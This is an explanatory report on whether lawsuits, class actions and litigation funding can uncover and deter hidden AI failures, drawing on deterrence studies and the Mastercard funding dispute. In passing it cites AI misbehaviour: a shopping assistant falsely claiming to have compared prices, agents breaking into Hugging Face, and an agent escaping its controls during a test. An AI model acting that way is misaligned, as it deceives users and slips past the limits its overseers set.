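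Reporters could look for scattered AI failures in much the same way. Twenty complaints describing similar conversations would be a reason to investigate, even before any plaintiff had obtained discovery. But the number of complaints would be a poor measure of how common the failure was, because news of one suit can prompt others.

To see how often journalists depend on legal sources, Shapira, a legal scholar, studied the 25 projects that won the Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting between 1995 and 2015. He judged legal sources essential to at least part of the story in 13 of them. He also asked the winning reporters, and most rated legal sources at least as important as he had.

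However, "legal sources" include documents that reporters got from the government under freedom-of-information laws. Such documents were the main legal source in four of the 13 projects. Lawsuits or official investigations were essential in the other nine, but some of those relied on regulators' work rather than private suits. One, for example, used investigations by regulators around the world to trace toxic ingredients from China. Prize-winning projects are also unusual, so the study doesn't show how much ordinary reporting relies on the courts.

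Court records seem to matter most when reporters investigate companies. Freedom-of-information laws do not apply to private businesses, and the reporters Shapira interviewed said company employees were less willing to talk than government officials. Six of the 25 prize-winning projects were about private companies, and five of those relied heavily on lawsuits or regulatory investigations. The sixth, about bribes Walmart paid in Mexico, used whistleblowers and internal documents.

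Court documents also make a story safer to publish because, as ProMarket explains, a reporter who describes them accurately is largely protected from a defamation suit. ProMarket adds that a judge's opinion can turn a mass of evidence into a clear account of what happened. Such an account is useful for a technical subject such as AI training, where a reporter might otherwise struggle to explain why test results matter.

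But journalists who rely on court files tend to miss harms that never reach court. Shapira gives the example of a DuPont factory in West Virginia that released a toxic chemical into local drinking water. People living nearby suffered more illness, but at first they could not sue because they did not know the chemical existed.

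## Do class actions and liability deter companies?

The threat of a class action seems to make companies less likely to fix prices or mislead their shareholders. The evidence that liability makes products safer is weaker, and scholars still disagree about it. None of the studies below covers AI developers, so the results apply to them only if they weigh costs in much the same way as a bakery or an aircraft maker.

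### What a company expects to pay

Whether a company takes a precaution depends partly on how much it expects to pay for harm, as Shavell argued. It can estimate that payment with a simple formula:

expected payment = harm × chance that someone notices × chance that someone then sues × chance that the suit succeeds × share of the harm the company pays

Suppose a sycophantic chatbot would do $100 million of harm to its users. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that outsiders will notice the pattern, a 50% chance that someone will then sue, and a 40% chance that the suit will end in a verdict or settlement requiring the developer to pay for half the harm. Its expected payment is $100 million × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or $3 million. If a test that would prevent all the harm costs $20 million, the developer saves money by skipping it, even though the harm to users is five times the cost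 of the test.

| What changes | Expected payment | Does the $20 million test pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 million | No |
| Class actions make a suit certain once someone notices | $6 million | No |
| Better detection raises the chance of notice to 90% | $9 million | No |
| The law triples damages | $9 million | No |
| Better detection and triple damages together | $27 million | Yes |

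Better detection alone could not solve this problem. Even if outsiders were certain to notice the flattery, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million, because many victims would still not sue or would lose. Higher damages could raise the expected payment above that amount. Multiplying damages by seven would make the test worth buying, and multiplying them by 33 would make the developer expect to pay for nearly all the harm.

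But the right multiplier depends on how well hidden the harm is. If everyone noticed the flattery, sued, won and recovered in full, triple damages would cost the developer $300 million for $100 million of harm. It might hold back a useful product as a result. American antitrust law triples damages in every private suit, even when the violation was easy to spot. *Antitrust Treble Damages and Economic Efficiency* (Sidak, 2026) notes that the legal scholars Richard Posner and Kenneth Dam thought this might deter too much.

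Block, Nold and Sidak (1978), in *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, applied similar reasoning to companies that secretly agree to overcharge. If the companies gain G from the overcharge and have a chance d of getting caught and paying t times that gain, they expect to keep G × (1 − dt). With triple damages, t is 3, so price-fixing pays only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. The researchers also assumed that larger overcharges are easier to detect, partly because more customers complain. Companies facing a greater threat would then overcharge less, but would not necessarily stop.

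The formula leaves out publicity, which may matter more than damages. In the chatbot example, the chance that someone notices and sues is 15%. If news of a suit would cost the developer $120 million in lost business, its expected losses rise by $18 million to $21 million, and the test becomes worthwhile. Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, cites a few studies in which the risk to their reputations deterred companies more than the money they might have to pay.

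Suits deter harm only to the extent that they cost careless companies more than careful ones. If a developer that ran the test would still expect to lose $2 million to weak suits, running it would save only $1 million in legal payments.

### Bread prices

Fitzpatrick's review argues that class actions deter companies. It comes from a research centre at Berkeley's law school and was funded by the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in the review's conclusion. Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has also served as an expert witness in dozens of class actions. He does acknowledge contrary studies, many of them in his notes.

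He distinguishes a lawsuit's effect on the defendant from its effect on everyone else. The first is easier to see. Almost a quarter of federal class-action settlements in one two-year period required the defendant to change its behaviour. Some banks, for example, had to stop processing debit-card payments in whatever order produced the most overdraft fees. A settlement could similarly require an AI developer to test for sycophancy before each launch.

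The oldest study of how a lawsuit affects companies that weren't sued is Block and colleagues' work on bread. Because researchers can't count secret price-fixing agreements, Block and colleagues measured how far the price of white bread exceeded the cost of its ingredients in 20 American cities between 1965 and 1976. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1980), this markup fell in neighbouring cities after the department brought a price-fixing case. Bakers there had not been sued, so fear of a suit is a plausible explanation.

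Bakers seem to have feared private class actions more than the government. Fitzpatrick reports that the government's enforcement budget had no effect on markups until 1972, by which time bakers also faced class actions for damages, which a 1966 rule change had made possible. Class-action settlements in the bread industry were almost ten times as large as the government's fines. Block and colleagues concluded that government cases deterred price-fixing largely because private suits followed them, although they called their results on consumer class actions "more tentative".

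The private suits in this study made getting caught more expensive, but they don't appear to have caught many bakers whom the government had missed. A private suit that follows a regulator's investigation of an AI company could have the same effect without revealing anything new. The study also covers only one industry half a century ago, and changes in wage costs and federal price controls during those years could also have affected markups.

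*Benefits from Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2008) claimed more broadly that private antitrust suits deter more than the Justice Department's criminal prosecutions do. Davis and Lande acknowledge in *Toward an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement* that most specialists have been more sceptical. They quote Thomas Rosch, a former federal trade commissioner, who called class actions for triple damages "almost as scandalous as the price-fixing cartels" they target, because the lawyers tend to win whatever the merits. If he is right, the suits deter less than the sums paid suggest, since honest companies pay too.

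### When shareholder suits became harder

Some of the best evidence on deterrence comes from court rulings that suddenly changed the threat of suits for some companies but not others. On 2 July 1999, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, made it much harder for shareholders to sue for fraud. In a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics, it held that shareholders must set out facts in their complaint, before discovery, showing that managers had been "deliberately reckless". Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard (2000), in *In re Silicon Graphics Inc*, explain that the decision surprised lawyers because the court had been the most lenient on this point.

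Shareholder class actions then fell by 43% in the Ninth Circuit but rose by 14% elsewhere. Plausibly Exogenous (2023), in *Shareholder Litigation*, attributes these figures to the finance researchers Alan Crane and Andrew Koch.

If suits deter misconduct, companies in the Ninth Circuit should have behaved worse after the ruling than companies elsewhere. Huang, Roychowdhury and Sletten (2020), in *Does litigation encourage or deter real earnings management?*, looked for business decisions that make this year's profits look better but hurt the company in the long term. For example, a manufacturer can make far more goods than it expects to sell, which spreads its fixed costs over more units and lowers the apparent cost of each one sold. It can also cut spending that pays off later. Shareholders of Hospira, a medical-products company, alleged that its managers had gutted quality control to raise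 short-term profits. An AI developer under pressure to show a profit could likewise cut safety testing.

The researchers compared the four years before the ruling with the four years after, and subtracted the change at companies outside the Ninth Circuit. If an index of manipulation rose from 10 to 14 in the Ninth Circuit and from 10 to 11 elsewhere, they would attribute three points to the ruling. They found a significant increase in manipulation. It was larger at companies that had issued optimistic statements and at those whose managers had been selling their own shares opportunistically, and smaller where large investors monitored the company.

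Courts rarely punish managers for a bad business decision, but shareholders can sue managers who lie about why they made it. Huang and colleagues think that when managers could mislead shareholders at less risk to themselves, they could also make the decisions those statements concealed at less risk. The same might apply to undisclosed alignment failures, since a developer that could deceive investors or customers about its testing with little risk would have less reason to test properly.

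Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, found that companies affected by the ruling also had to correct their published accounts more often. However, the Ninth Circuit includes Silicon Valley, and technology shares crashed less than a year after the ruling. Huang and colleagues found no sign that the two groups had been diverging before 1999, but that can't rule out an effect of the crash, which came afterwards.

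Other research on the ruling is less favourable to lawsuits. Brogaard, Le and colleagues (2019) found no excessive manipulation of earnings after it, but did find that share prices rose at companies where institutions such as pension funds held large stakes. Their wider study suggests that the threat of shareholder suits may have driven some companies off the American stock market.

Johnson and colleagues had also found that the ruling raised technology companies' share prices, particularly in the Ninth Circuit. The gain was larger for companies more likely to be sued, perhaps because investors welcomed fewer weak claims. But it was smaller for companies more likely to be sued for actual fraud, which suggests investors still valued some protection. Pritchard had no obvious reason to want this result, since he had written the Securities and Exchange Commission's brief in the case and the commission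 had warned that such a strict standard would hurt investors.

Share prices also measure only what is good for shareholders. Lawsuits over a harmful chatbot could reduce its developer's value and still be worthwhile because they would benefit the chatbot's users.

Shareholders who lose the power to sue may find other ways to control managers. Crane and Koch, in *Shareholder Litigation and Ownership Structure*, found that after the ruling, individuals' shares in the affected companies tended to pass to institutions, which can put more pressure on managers. At companies where ownership did not change, performance fell. Chatbot users have no such substitute, because a large investor cannot take over their conversations and complain for them. The natural experiment effectively ended in 2007, when the Supreme Court set an easier standard in *Tellabs*, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) explain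 in *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism*.

Some states have also limited derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues managers on the company's behalf. Under "universal demand" laws, the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, and boards seldom agree to sue their own colleagues. Huang and colleagues found that earnings manipulation rose after these limits too. But they cite two studies that found benefits from reducing the threat of derivative suits. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies published more forecasts, both optimistic and pessimistic, and Lin, Liu and Manso found that companies innovated more. Fear of suits may therefore discourage openness and useful risk-taking as well as misconduct.

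### Do suits make companies more open?

In 2010, the Supreme Court's *Morrison* decision protected some foreign companies from American shareholder class actions. Two studies in Fitzpatrick's review, one by Naughton and colleagues and one by Sikochi, found that these companies then told their shareholders less. This is encouraging for uncovering hidden alignment failures, because it suggests that the prospect of a suit can lead companies to disclose information before anyone sues.

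Nelson and Pritchard studied a larger group of companies from 1996 to 2010. Those most likely to face a suit published more warnings about risks to their business, updated them more often and wrote them more readably. The gap narrowed after 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring every company to describe its risks. The rule therefore had some of the same effect as the threat of suits. But companies also publish warnings to protect themselves, because American law shields some forecasts from suit if a meaningful warning accompanies them. An AI developer could warn that "our models may behave unexpectedly" without revealing any particular failure.

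Fitzpatrick found only one contrary study, in which Canadian companies disclosed more than American ones even though fraud suits were a weaker threat in Canada. He reasonably gives it little weight because the two countries differ in many other ways. But he also calls the evidence on class actions "uncontroverted", which is hard to accept given the share-price studies of the 1999 ruling.

Suits may also deter companies that have not been sued. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal examined earnings manipulation from 1997 to 2008 and found that companies tended to copy others in their industry or area that had been caught, but not those that had faced a class action or punishment by the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI developers watch one another closely, so a successful suit against one could plausibly discourage the rest from taking the same shortcut.

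### Can companies see a suit coming?

A company must have some idea what it might be sued for before the threat of a lawsuit can deter it. Legal scholar Linda Simard sent a questionnaire to the chief lawyer of every Fortune 500 company, asking whether they could have predicted the class actions they had faced. Fitzpatrick reports that for some types of suit, respondents rated their ability to predict it as "moderate" or "high" more than 90% of the time. Even for suits based on a completely new legal theory, the figure was 25%.

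Lawyers may overestimate in hindsight what they could have foreseen, but their answers suggest that companies would anticipate many suits over false advertising or failure to warn. AI developers would find it harder to predict how courts will treat a chatbot's flattery, because judges have only begun to consider it. Developers also cannot predict a suit over a failure they have not noticed.

The survey also shows that companies sometimes go ahead with an activity even when they expect to be sued. Fitzpatrick suggests this may be because damages are too low, or because the activity does more good than harm even after the company pays for the damage.

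Lawsuits may also fail to deter companies if the people who make the decisions don't bear the cost. A suit over a 2026 launch might end in 2031, by which time the executive who approved the launch may have left with a bonus. Fitzpatrick replies that companies can tie pay to later results, for example by delaying when managers receive their shares. He adds that if executives ignored lawsuits for this reason, they would also ignore lost customers, which few critics believe. The comparison is inexact, though, because customers can leave within weeks, while a suit takes years.

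### Doctors, drivers and dangerous products

Studies of physical injury might be a better guide to chatbot harms than studies of shareholders. Researchers often examine "tort reforms", state laws that make it harder for injured people to sue or limit the damages they can win. If liability deters carelessness, injuries should rise after such a law passes. Fitzpatrick's notes list studies with conflicting results, including those below.

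| Setting | Evidence that liability prevents harm | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Zabinski and Black found that non-fatal complications rose after malpractice reforms; Shepherd found that deaths rose | Kessler and McClellan found no such effect on deaths or complications; Frakes and Jena found none on births |
| Road accidents | Rubin and Shepherd found that one type of reform increased deaths | They also found that other reforms reduced deaths |
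| Industrial safety | Viscusi and Moore found that industries facing more liability spent more on product research | They also found that the effect may fade or reverse when liability grows too large |

Fitzpatrick says that most studies support deterrence. That seems true of the studies he lists, but counting them gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones. One study he cites in support, by Weiler and colleagues, linked more malpractice suits to fewer negligent injuries, but the result was not statistically significant.

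The sharpest disagreement has been over product liability, a manufacturer's liability to customers its product injures. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that this liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. Companies already have reason to make such products safe, because injuries drive away customers and attract regulators, so the benefit of liability is only the additional safety it produces.

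Evidence from small aircraft, a childhood vaccine and American roads shows little sign that liability adds much to safety. Between 1976 and 1986, annual liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose from $24 million to $210 million, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. One study suggested that liability made flying more dangerous, because higher prices led people to keep flying older planes. Suits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, yet the vaccine stayed the same. John Graham's study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 also found no measurable benefit from liability.

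Each dollar that reaches a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) compare this to a cash machine that charges a $100 fee for every $100 withdrawn.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that none of these studies examined what would happen if injured customers could not sue at all. The studies looked at the shift from negligence, where a victim must show that the company was careless, to stricter rules, where a victim need only show that the product was defective. If a company already had to pay damages for carelessness, adding a stricter rule might change little, but removing both rules could change a great deal.

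Goldberg and Zipursky also object to the choice of products, because aircraft makers have strong reasons to prevent crashes even without lawsuits, and vaccine makers can't easily redesign a vaccine. They cite interviews with executives at large companies, published by Eads and Reuter in 1983, in which product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. However, the executives often could not tell what changes the law required. Graham also thought lawsuits had sometimes brought safety improvements sooner.

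Their best argument here is that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation reinforce one another. A suit may lead to news coverage, which may prompt a regulator to act. If so, researchers who credit the regulator with any resulting improvement will underestimate the suit's effect. GM's ignition switch recall, for example, followed evidence from the Melton family's lawsuit.

In their rejoinder, Polinsky and Shavell deny wanting to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They note that their critics cite no study showing that product liability has reduced accidents. They also doubt that lawsuits add much publicity when a product is popular, since its problems would probably become public anyway.

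Their doubts concern widely sold products, which include ChatGPT, but they assume that customers and regulators can see the danger. They also accept that market pressure may fail when harm is infrequent or hard to trace to its source. Harm from sycophancy can be hard to trace, and American regulators have few rules about it to enforce, so liability probably adds more for ChatGPT than it does for aircraft.

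Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as people living near a chemical plant. Strangers are not customers, so they cannot punish the company by buying something else. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers harms a stranger in this sense.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability is a weak deterrent when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for, which is one reason Shavell recommended combining it with regulation. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected payment is at most $50 million. It would not spend $100 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk, even if every victim was sure to sue and win. Raising damages after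 the catastrophe would not help, because the company would already be bankrupt.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. While it still had the money, the developer would in effect pay for the catastrophe it had risked. Weil would allow these awards even without the malice or recklessness that American courts normally require. He also supports requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine the risk before a release.

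To see how large the awards might be, suppose the same model also has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that costs someone $1 million. The developer's expected payment for the catastrophe is $950 million less than the expected harm. To make up the difference, a court would have to award $9.5 billion in punitive damages after the near miss, because the developer has only a 1 in 10 chance of facing that award. The developer could afford to pay it, and its expected liability would now far exceed the $100 million cost of the precaution.

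An award like that would be very hard to defend in an American court. It is 9,500 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The Court lets judges consider potential harm as well as actual harm, which gives Weil's proposal some support. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

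Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the jury in this example put the risk at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall from $9.5 billion to $950 million. Experts disagree about the risks of AI by much more than a factor of ten, so the size of an award might depend mostly on which expert the jury believed.

The proposal also depends on a near miss that happens before the catastrophe, harms somebody and becomes public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which could in principle sue. But if an agent escapes its controls during a test and does no damage, there may be no plaintiff. The developer would also have a strong reason to settle quietly with anyone who was harmed, since a public trial could cost it billions.

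Punitive damages may not do much to prevent rare accidents. A study by Viscusi, which Fitzpatrick cites as contrary evidence, found that they had no effect on the number of chemical accidents or the resulting deaths. The awards Weil has in mind would be a far greater threat than anything chemical companies have faced. They might therefore work where ordinary punitive damages have not, but no court has tried them.

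## Which lawsuits do outside funders pay for?

Outside funders mostly pay for lawsuits that could recover many times what they cost to bring. A funder would probably choose a suit about pirated books over one about a chatbot that cost millions of people a few dollars each, even if the second would reveal far more about how the chatbot behaves. If nobody will pay for a suit, the developer has little reason to fear it.

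### How a funding agreement works

The US Government Accountability Office's *Third-Party Litigation Financing* (2022) explains that a plaintiff whose suit fails owes the funder nothing. Commercial agreements typically provide millions of dollars. In a separate market, funders give individual plaintiffs smaller sums, typically under $10,000, for living expenses. That might help someone who lost his job after a breakdown wait for a trial, but it would not pay experts to analyse a chatbot's logs.

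The funder may take a percentage of the recovery, a multiple of what it invested, or a mix of the two. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2024), a report on patent suits, found that some funders take two to three times their investment before the patent owner gets anything.

How a funder is paid affects when it wants to settle. Suppose a funder has invested $10 million, the defendant offers $35 million, and the plaintiffs have a 40% chance of winning $300 million at trial. A funder who is owed the first $30 million would be paid in full from the settlement, so it has no reason to risk a trial. The plaintiffs would share only $5 million and might prefer a trial. But a funder who is owed a quarter of the recovery would get $8.75 million from the settlement and an average of $30 million from a trial, so it might prefer a trial too.

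The funding contract determines who makes decisions about a lawsuit. Every commercial funder that GAO interviewed in 2022 said it made no decisions about litigation strategy. Burford Capital, one of the largest funders, quotes this finding with approval in *GAO report on legal finance reflects positively on industry* (2023). But according to Ivashkiv (2025), Burford clashed with Sysco, a food distributor, over suits it had funded against Sysco's own suppliers. Sysco wanted to accept an early settlement in 2022, partly to protect its relationships with the suppliers. Burford refused because it wanted to hold out for more money.

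The people GAO interviewed about patent suits disagreed on how common such conflicts are. Technology companies, mediators and a judge said funders can complicate and prolong negotiations. Funders said their agreements let the plaintiff settle at any time and generally reward an early settlement.

In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal must approve settlements of opt-out claims because class members who have not joined a suit cannot tell their lawyers whether to accept an offer, according to the tribunal's judgment in *Walter Hugh Merricks CBE v Mastercard Incorporated and Others* (2025).

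Funded claims carry more risk in England than in the United States, because the loser in England generally pays the winner's costs too. In October 2026, carmakers asked the High Court for more than £120 million in interim costs after largely defeating claims over diesel emissions, and the claimants warned that their insurance might not cover it (Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*). Lead claimants in Australian class actions faced a similar risk, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Litigation Funding* credits funders with largely solving the problem by protecting them from the other side's costs.

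### Two claims that each cost $10 million

Suppose a group of publishers asks a funder for $10 million to sue an AI developer for copying their books. The funder thinks the publishers have a 40% chance of recovering $300 million, of which it would take a quarter. On average it would receive 0.4 × $300 million × 0.25, or $30 million, for a profit of $20 million. It would lose its whole investment six times out of ten, but a funder with many such cases could offset those losses with its wins. If the suit took six years, the average return would be about 20% a year.

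Suppose an AI shopping assistant learned in training to say that it had compared prices when it had not, and two million users each overpaid by $4. Their suit would also cost $10 million, but it could recover only $8 million. A funder would lose money even if the users were certain to win and gave it every dollar recovered.

| | Publishers | Shopping-assistant users | The same users, if the law gave each of them $100 |
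|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the suit | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Recovery if it succeeds | $300 million | $8 million | $200 million |
| Chance of success | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Funder's average receipts, at a quarter of the recovery | $30 million | $0.8 million | $20 million |
| Funder's average profit or loss | $20 million profit | $9.2 million loss | $10 million profit |

The publishers could prove much of their case with a list of the files the developer copied. The users would need a sample of conversations, the developer's test results, and the training data that led the assistant to make false claims. The users' suit would therefore reveal more about the model, and most of the two million users would learn that they had overpaid. But the funder can't charge anyone for this information, because its contract gives it only a share of the money.

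A funder that wants to receive m times its investment on average will back a suit only if

p × s × R ≥ m × C

where p is the chance of success, s is the funder's share, R is the recovery and C is the cost. If it wants to double its money, and the other terms stay the same, a $10 million suit must be able to recover at least $200 million. At $4 each, that would take 50 million users. Even if AI tools cut the cost of the suit to $1 million, it would take five million.

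Lawmakers can change this by setting a minimum payment for each victim, as some American privacy and consumer laws do. At $100 per user, the shopping-assistant suit would become a good investment. However, the developer would then owe $200 million for $8 million of harm, which would be hard to justify unless such failures usually stayed hidden.

The risk of paying the other side's costs makes all of these suits less attractive. If losing meant paying the developer another $8 million, the funder's average profit on the publishers' suit would fall from $20 million to $15.2 million.

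### What funders choose in practice

The best regular figures on American funding come from a survey by Westfleet Advisors, which advises on funding deals. The survey identified 39 active funders, which committed $2.8 billion to new deals in 2025, though a small portion of them provided most of the money. Bloomberg Law's *Big LitFi Report Is a Bit Skinnier This Year* (2026) notes that the funders report their own figures anonymously. ABA Journal's *BigLaw's share of litigation funding dropped in 2025* reports 346 new deals in 2025.

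Risk & Insurance's *Litigation Finance Capital Commitments Rebound 23% After Two-Year Contraction* (2026) reports that deals for a single case averaged about $4.5 million, less than half the cost of the hypothetical suits above. Portfolio deals, which finance several cases at once, averaged $19.6 million and received 64% of the money. Patent suits received 27%. The survey counted only one new funder, while others were winding down.

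Some investors have become more cautious about funding lawsuits. People in the industry blamed lower payouts, longer waits for trial and changes in regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Finance Hits a Wall After Bets on Huge Gains Falter* (2025). Suits over AI behaviour would have trouble competing for scarce money because they need expensive experts and raise legal questions that courts have not yet answered.

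Nobody knows exactly how large the industry is. Bloomberg Law put it at $20 billion in November 2025 and at $16.1 billion a month later. Experts told GAO in 2022 that they also lacked good data on funders' profits. GAO drew its own figures from a sample of funders that could not represent the whole industry, along with interviews and a discussion among 12 experts.

Almost all the patent funders that GAO interviewed for its 2024 report said they typically backed 5% or fewer of the cases they considered. They looked for strong patents. One preferred cases in which an inventor had shown an idea to a company that then used it without permission, because juries find such stories compelling.

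Burford and other defenders of funding argue that this selectiveness keeps out weak claims, since a funder earns nothing from a case that fails. The technology companies GAO interviewed disagreed. Most said that more than half the patent suits against them had confirmed or suspected outside funding, and that many of these claims were weak. Both sides have a financial interest in their answer. A weak claim can still be a good investment if the defendant settles. The median cost of taking a patent suit through trial can exceed $3 million, so a company might sensibly pay $1 million to end a suit it expected to win.

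Some of the earliest statistical evidence comes from Abrams and Chen's *A Market for Justice* (2013), which examined the effects of litigation funding in Australia, where the High Court confirmed in 2006 that the practice was lawful. According to an essay Abrams wrote for the Cato Institute, he combined data from IMF Australia, a funder with more than half the market, with court statistics and records of how often later judgments cited each case. Abrams and Chen found some evidence that funding was associated with more litigation and heavier caseloads. Funded cases were also more prominent than comparable unfunded ones. They concluded that the overall effect on society was ambiguous.

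*Can Markets Stimulate Rights?* (Chen, 2015) offers an explanation for that prominence, using a mathematical model in which funders are experts at reducing uncertainty and so prefer cases that raise new legal issues. Consistent with this, other judgments cited funded cases more often than comparable cases, and higher courts reversed funded cases less often. Courts also spent more and had longer backlogs where there was more litigation funding.

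If Chen is right, a funder might be attracted to the first big suit over an AI agent's behaviour because few others could judge its chances. But Chen measured how useful a judgment was to other judges, not whether the suit uncovered hidden facts. Funders may also have picked cases that would have become prominent anyway. The shopping-assistant suit would not attract a funder even if it raised a new legal issue, because there is too little money to recover.

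Funding can also change how a defendant fights. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on motions to exhaust a family that can afford only $1 million in legal fees. If a funder is paying the family's lawyers, the developer may decide not to file those motions. Antill and Grenadier (2023), in *Financing the litigation arms race*, include this effect in a mathematical model of settlement bargaining. Funding strengthens the plaintiff, which leads to larger payments and the wider losses they can cause. But it can deter the defendant from costly tactics, and the saving can leave the two sides better off overall. They also find that funding does not necessarily encourage frivolous suits.

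The calculation covers only the plaintiff and the defendant. It leaves out what the public learns from a suit and any harm that other companies avoid causing because of it, so it probably understates the value of a suit that exposes a dangerous model.

### The fight over the Mastercard settlement

A British claimant's dispute with his own funder shows what can happen when a suit recovers little for each person. Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, sued Mastercard in 2016 on behalf of about 44 million people, alleging that unlawful fees on card payments had raised shop prices. The European Commission had already found the fees unlawful, so the suit was meant to recover money for consumers rather than expose the conduct.

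Merricks claimed about £14 billion, or roughly £320 per person. He lost important points at trial and agreed to settle for £200 million, about £4.50 per person. His funder, Innsworth, had spent more than £41 million and wanted to continue the case, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal approved the settlement because Merricks was unlikely to win much more (*Innsworth Capital v Competition Appeal Tribunal*, High Court, 2026).

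Innsworth, the claimants' funder, began a separate arbitration against their representative, Merricks, alleging that he had not done his best to maximise its return. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the defendant, Mastercard, agreed as part of the settlement to cover him for up to £10 million against action by Innsworth. The tribunal was satisfied that this had not made the settlement unfair, but another representative might hesitate to accept a good offer if it meant a personal legal dispute with a funder.

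Innsworth asked for £179 million of the £200 million. It had agreed to provide just under £60 million, and said its contract entitled it to three times that. It proposed to offer each class member an equal share and take its money from whatever they did not claim. Each share would have been £4.50, which few people would bother to claim, so almost all the money would have been left for Innsworth.

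The tribunal instead reserved £100 million for the class. It expected about 5% of class members to come forward and planned to pay each claimant £45. It gave Innsworth its expenses, estimated at £45.5 million, plus a profit of half that amount, for a total of about £68 million.

Innsworth challenged the decision and lost in June 2026. Two months later it dropped the arbitration, and the tribunal ordered that Innsworth receive just over £62.5 million (Law Society of Ireland's *Row over British Mastercard claim settled* (2026)). Merricks expects consumers to get their money in the first half of 2027, according to New Law Journal's *Merricks approaches payout day* (2026).

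Critics have reason to dislike this result. After more than a decade, about 95% of the class will probably receive nothing. Lord Justice Males said in the High Court that "the lawyers and the experts did very well". He also thought that £68 million was not a bad result for a funder that would probably have lost everything at the next trial.

But Innsworth's complaint has some merit. A profit of 50% over eight years is only about 5% a year if the funder pays everything at the start, though Innsworth would have earned a higher annual rate because it spent the money gradually. Funders also need successful cases to pay for failures. If each success returned only 1.5 times the investment, a funder would have to succeed in two out of three cases to break even. Evidence cited in the judgment shows that Omni Bridgeway, an Australian funder, made an average profit of 1.2 times its investment across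 all its completed cases, including the ones it lost.

In a statement quoted in Legal Futures' *Litigation funder fails in bid for greater profit from Mastercard claim*, Innsworth warned that low returns would push investors towards safer claims and leave "some significant actions" without funding. Merricks did not expect the ruling to deter other funders. The tribunal had stressed that its approach was for an exceptionally poor settlement and was not a guide for better ones. Even so, a funder considering an AI suit would have to consider that a tribunal might reduce its return years later.

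### What the rules allow

British funders also cannot enforce many agreements for a percentage of the damages, because of the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *PACCAR*. According to Akin's *UK Government Omits PACCAR Fix From 2026 King's Speech* (2026), a return based on a multiple of the money invested is generally safer. As the settlement example above shows, such a return can make a funder keener to settle once an offer covers it.

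The previous government introduced a bill to reverse *PACCAR*, but Parliament did not pass it before the 2024 election. In June 2025 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended reversing the ruling immediately and retrospectively, according to Mondaq. It also proposed light regulation of funders. The government accepted both ideas in December 2025, but Dechert's *UK Government to Legislate on Litigation Funding* says the change would not be retrospective, so existing agreements could remain open to challenge.

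The government left the bill out of its programme in May 2026 and had still set no date for it by September. Rose reports that in a parliamentary debate that month, Lord Arbuthnot said Alan Bates could never have brought the Horizon suit without a funder. That suit is probably the best British example in favour of funding, because it exposed faults that the Post Office had denied for years.

Lawyers may soon be able to take on more of the risk themselves. In July 2026 the British government proposed letting them work for a share of the damages in opt-out competition claims, which the law now forbids (Law360's *UK Eyes Lifting DBA Funding Ban In Opt-Out Class Actions*). The change would not help most people harmed by a chatbot, because their claims are not about competition.

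Critics gained new evidence in December 2026 from an interim report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. *FCA exposes fragility of claims firms backed by "opaque" funding* (Rose, 2026) describes the report, which covers firms that collect consumer claims in bulk, mainly over hidden commissions on car loans. On average, the firms had access to funding worth 59 times their annual revenue. The FCA found that more than £580 million backed over six million claims, with very little information about who had provided the money. It also found misleading advertising and possible conflicts of interest, and suspected serious financial crime in some cases.

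Funders will sometimes pay for millions of small claims if each is worth enough and a firm can process them in bulk. Firms could recruit chatbot users the same way, which might help reveal a failure spread across many users. But a firm that earns money by signing people up has little reason to check carefully whether a chatbot caused their losses. The FCA is considering whether to regulate portfolio funding and plans to publish its final report in May 2027.

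The European Union has no general law on litigation funders, though the Representative Actions Directive places limits on those who fund consumer suits. In 2022 the European Parliament asked for wider rules, under which claimants would normally keep at least 60% of any award. The European Commission has since studied the market but has not proposed such a law.

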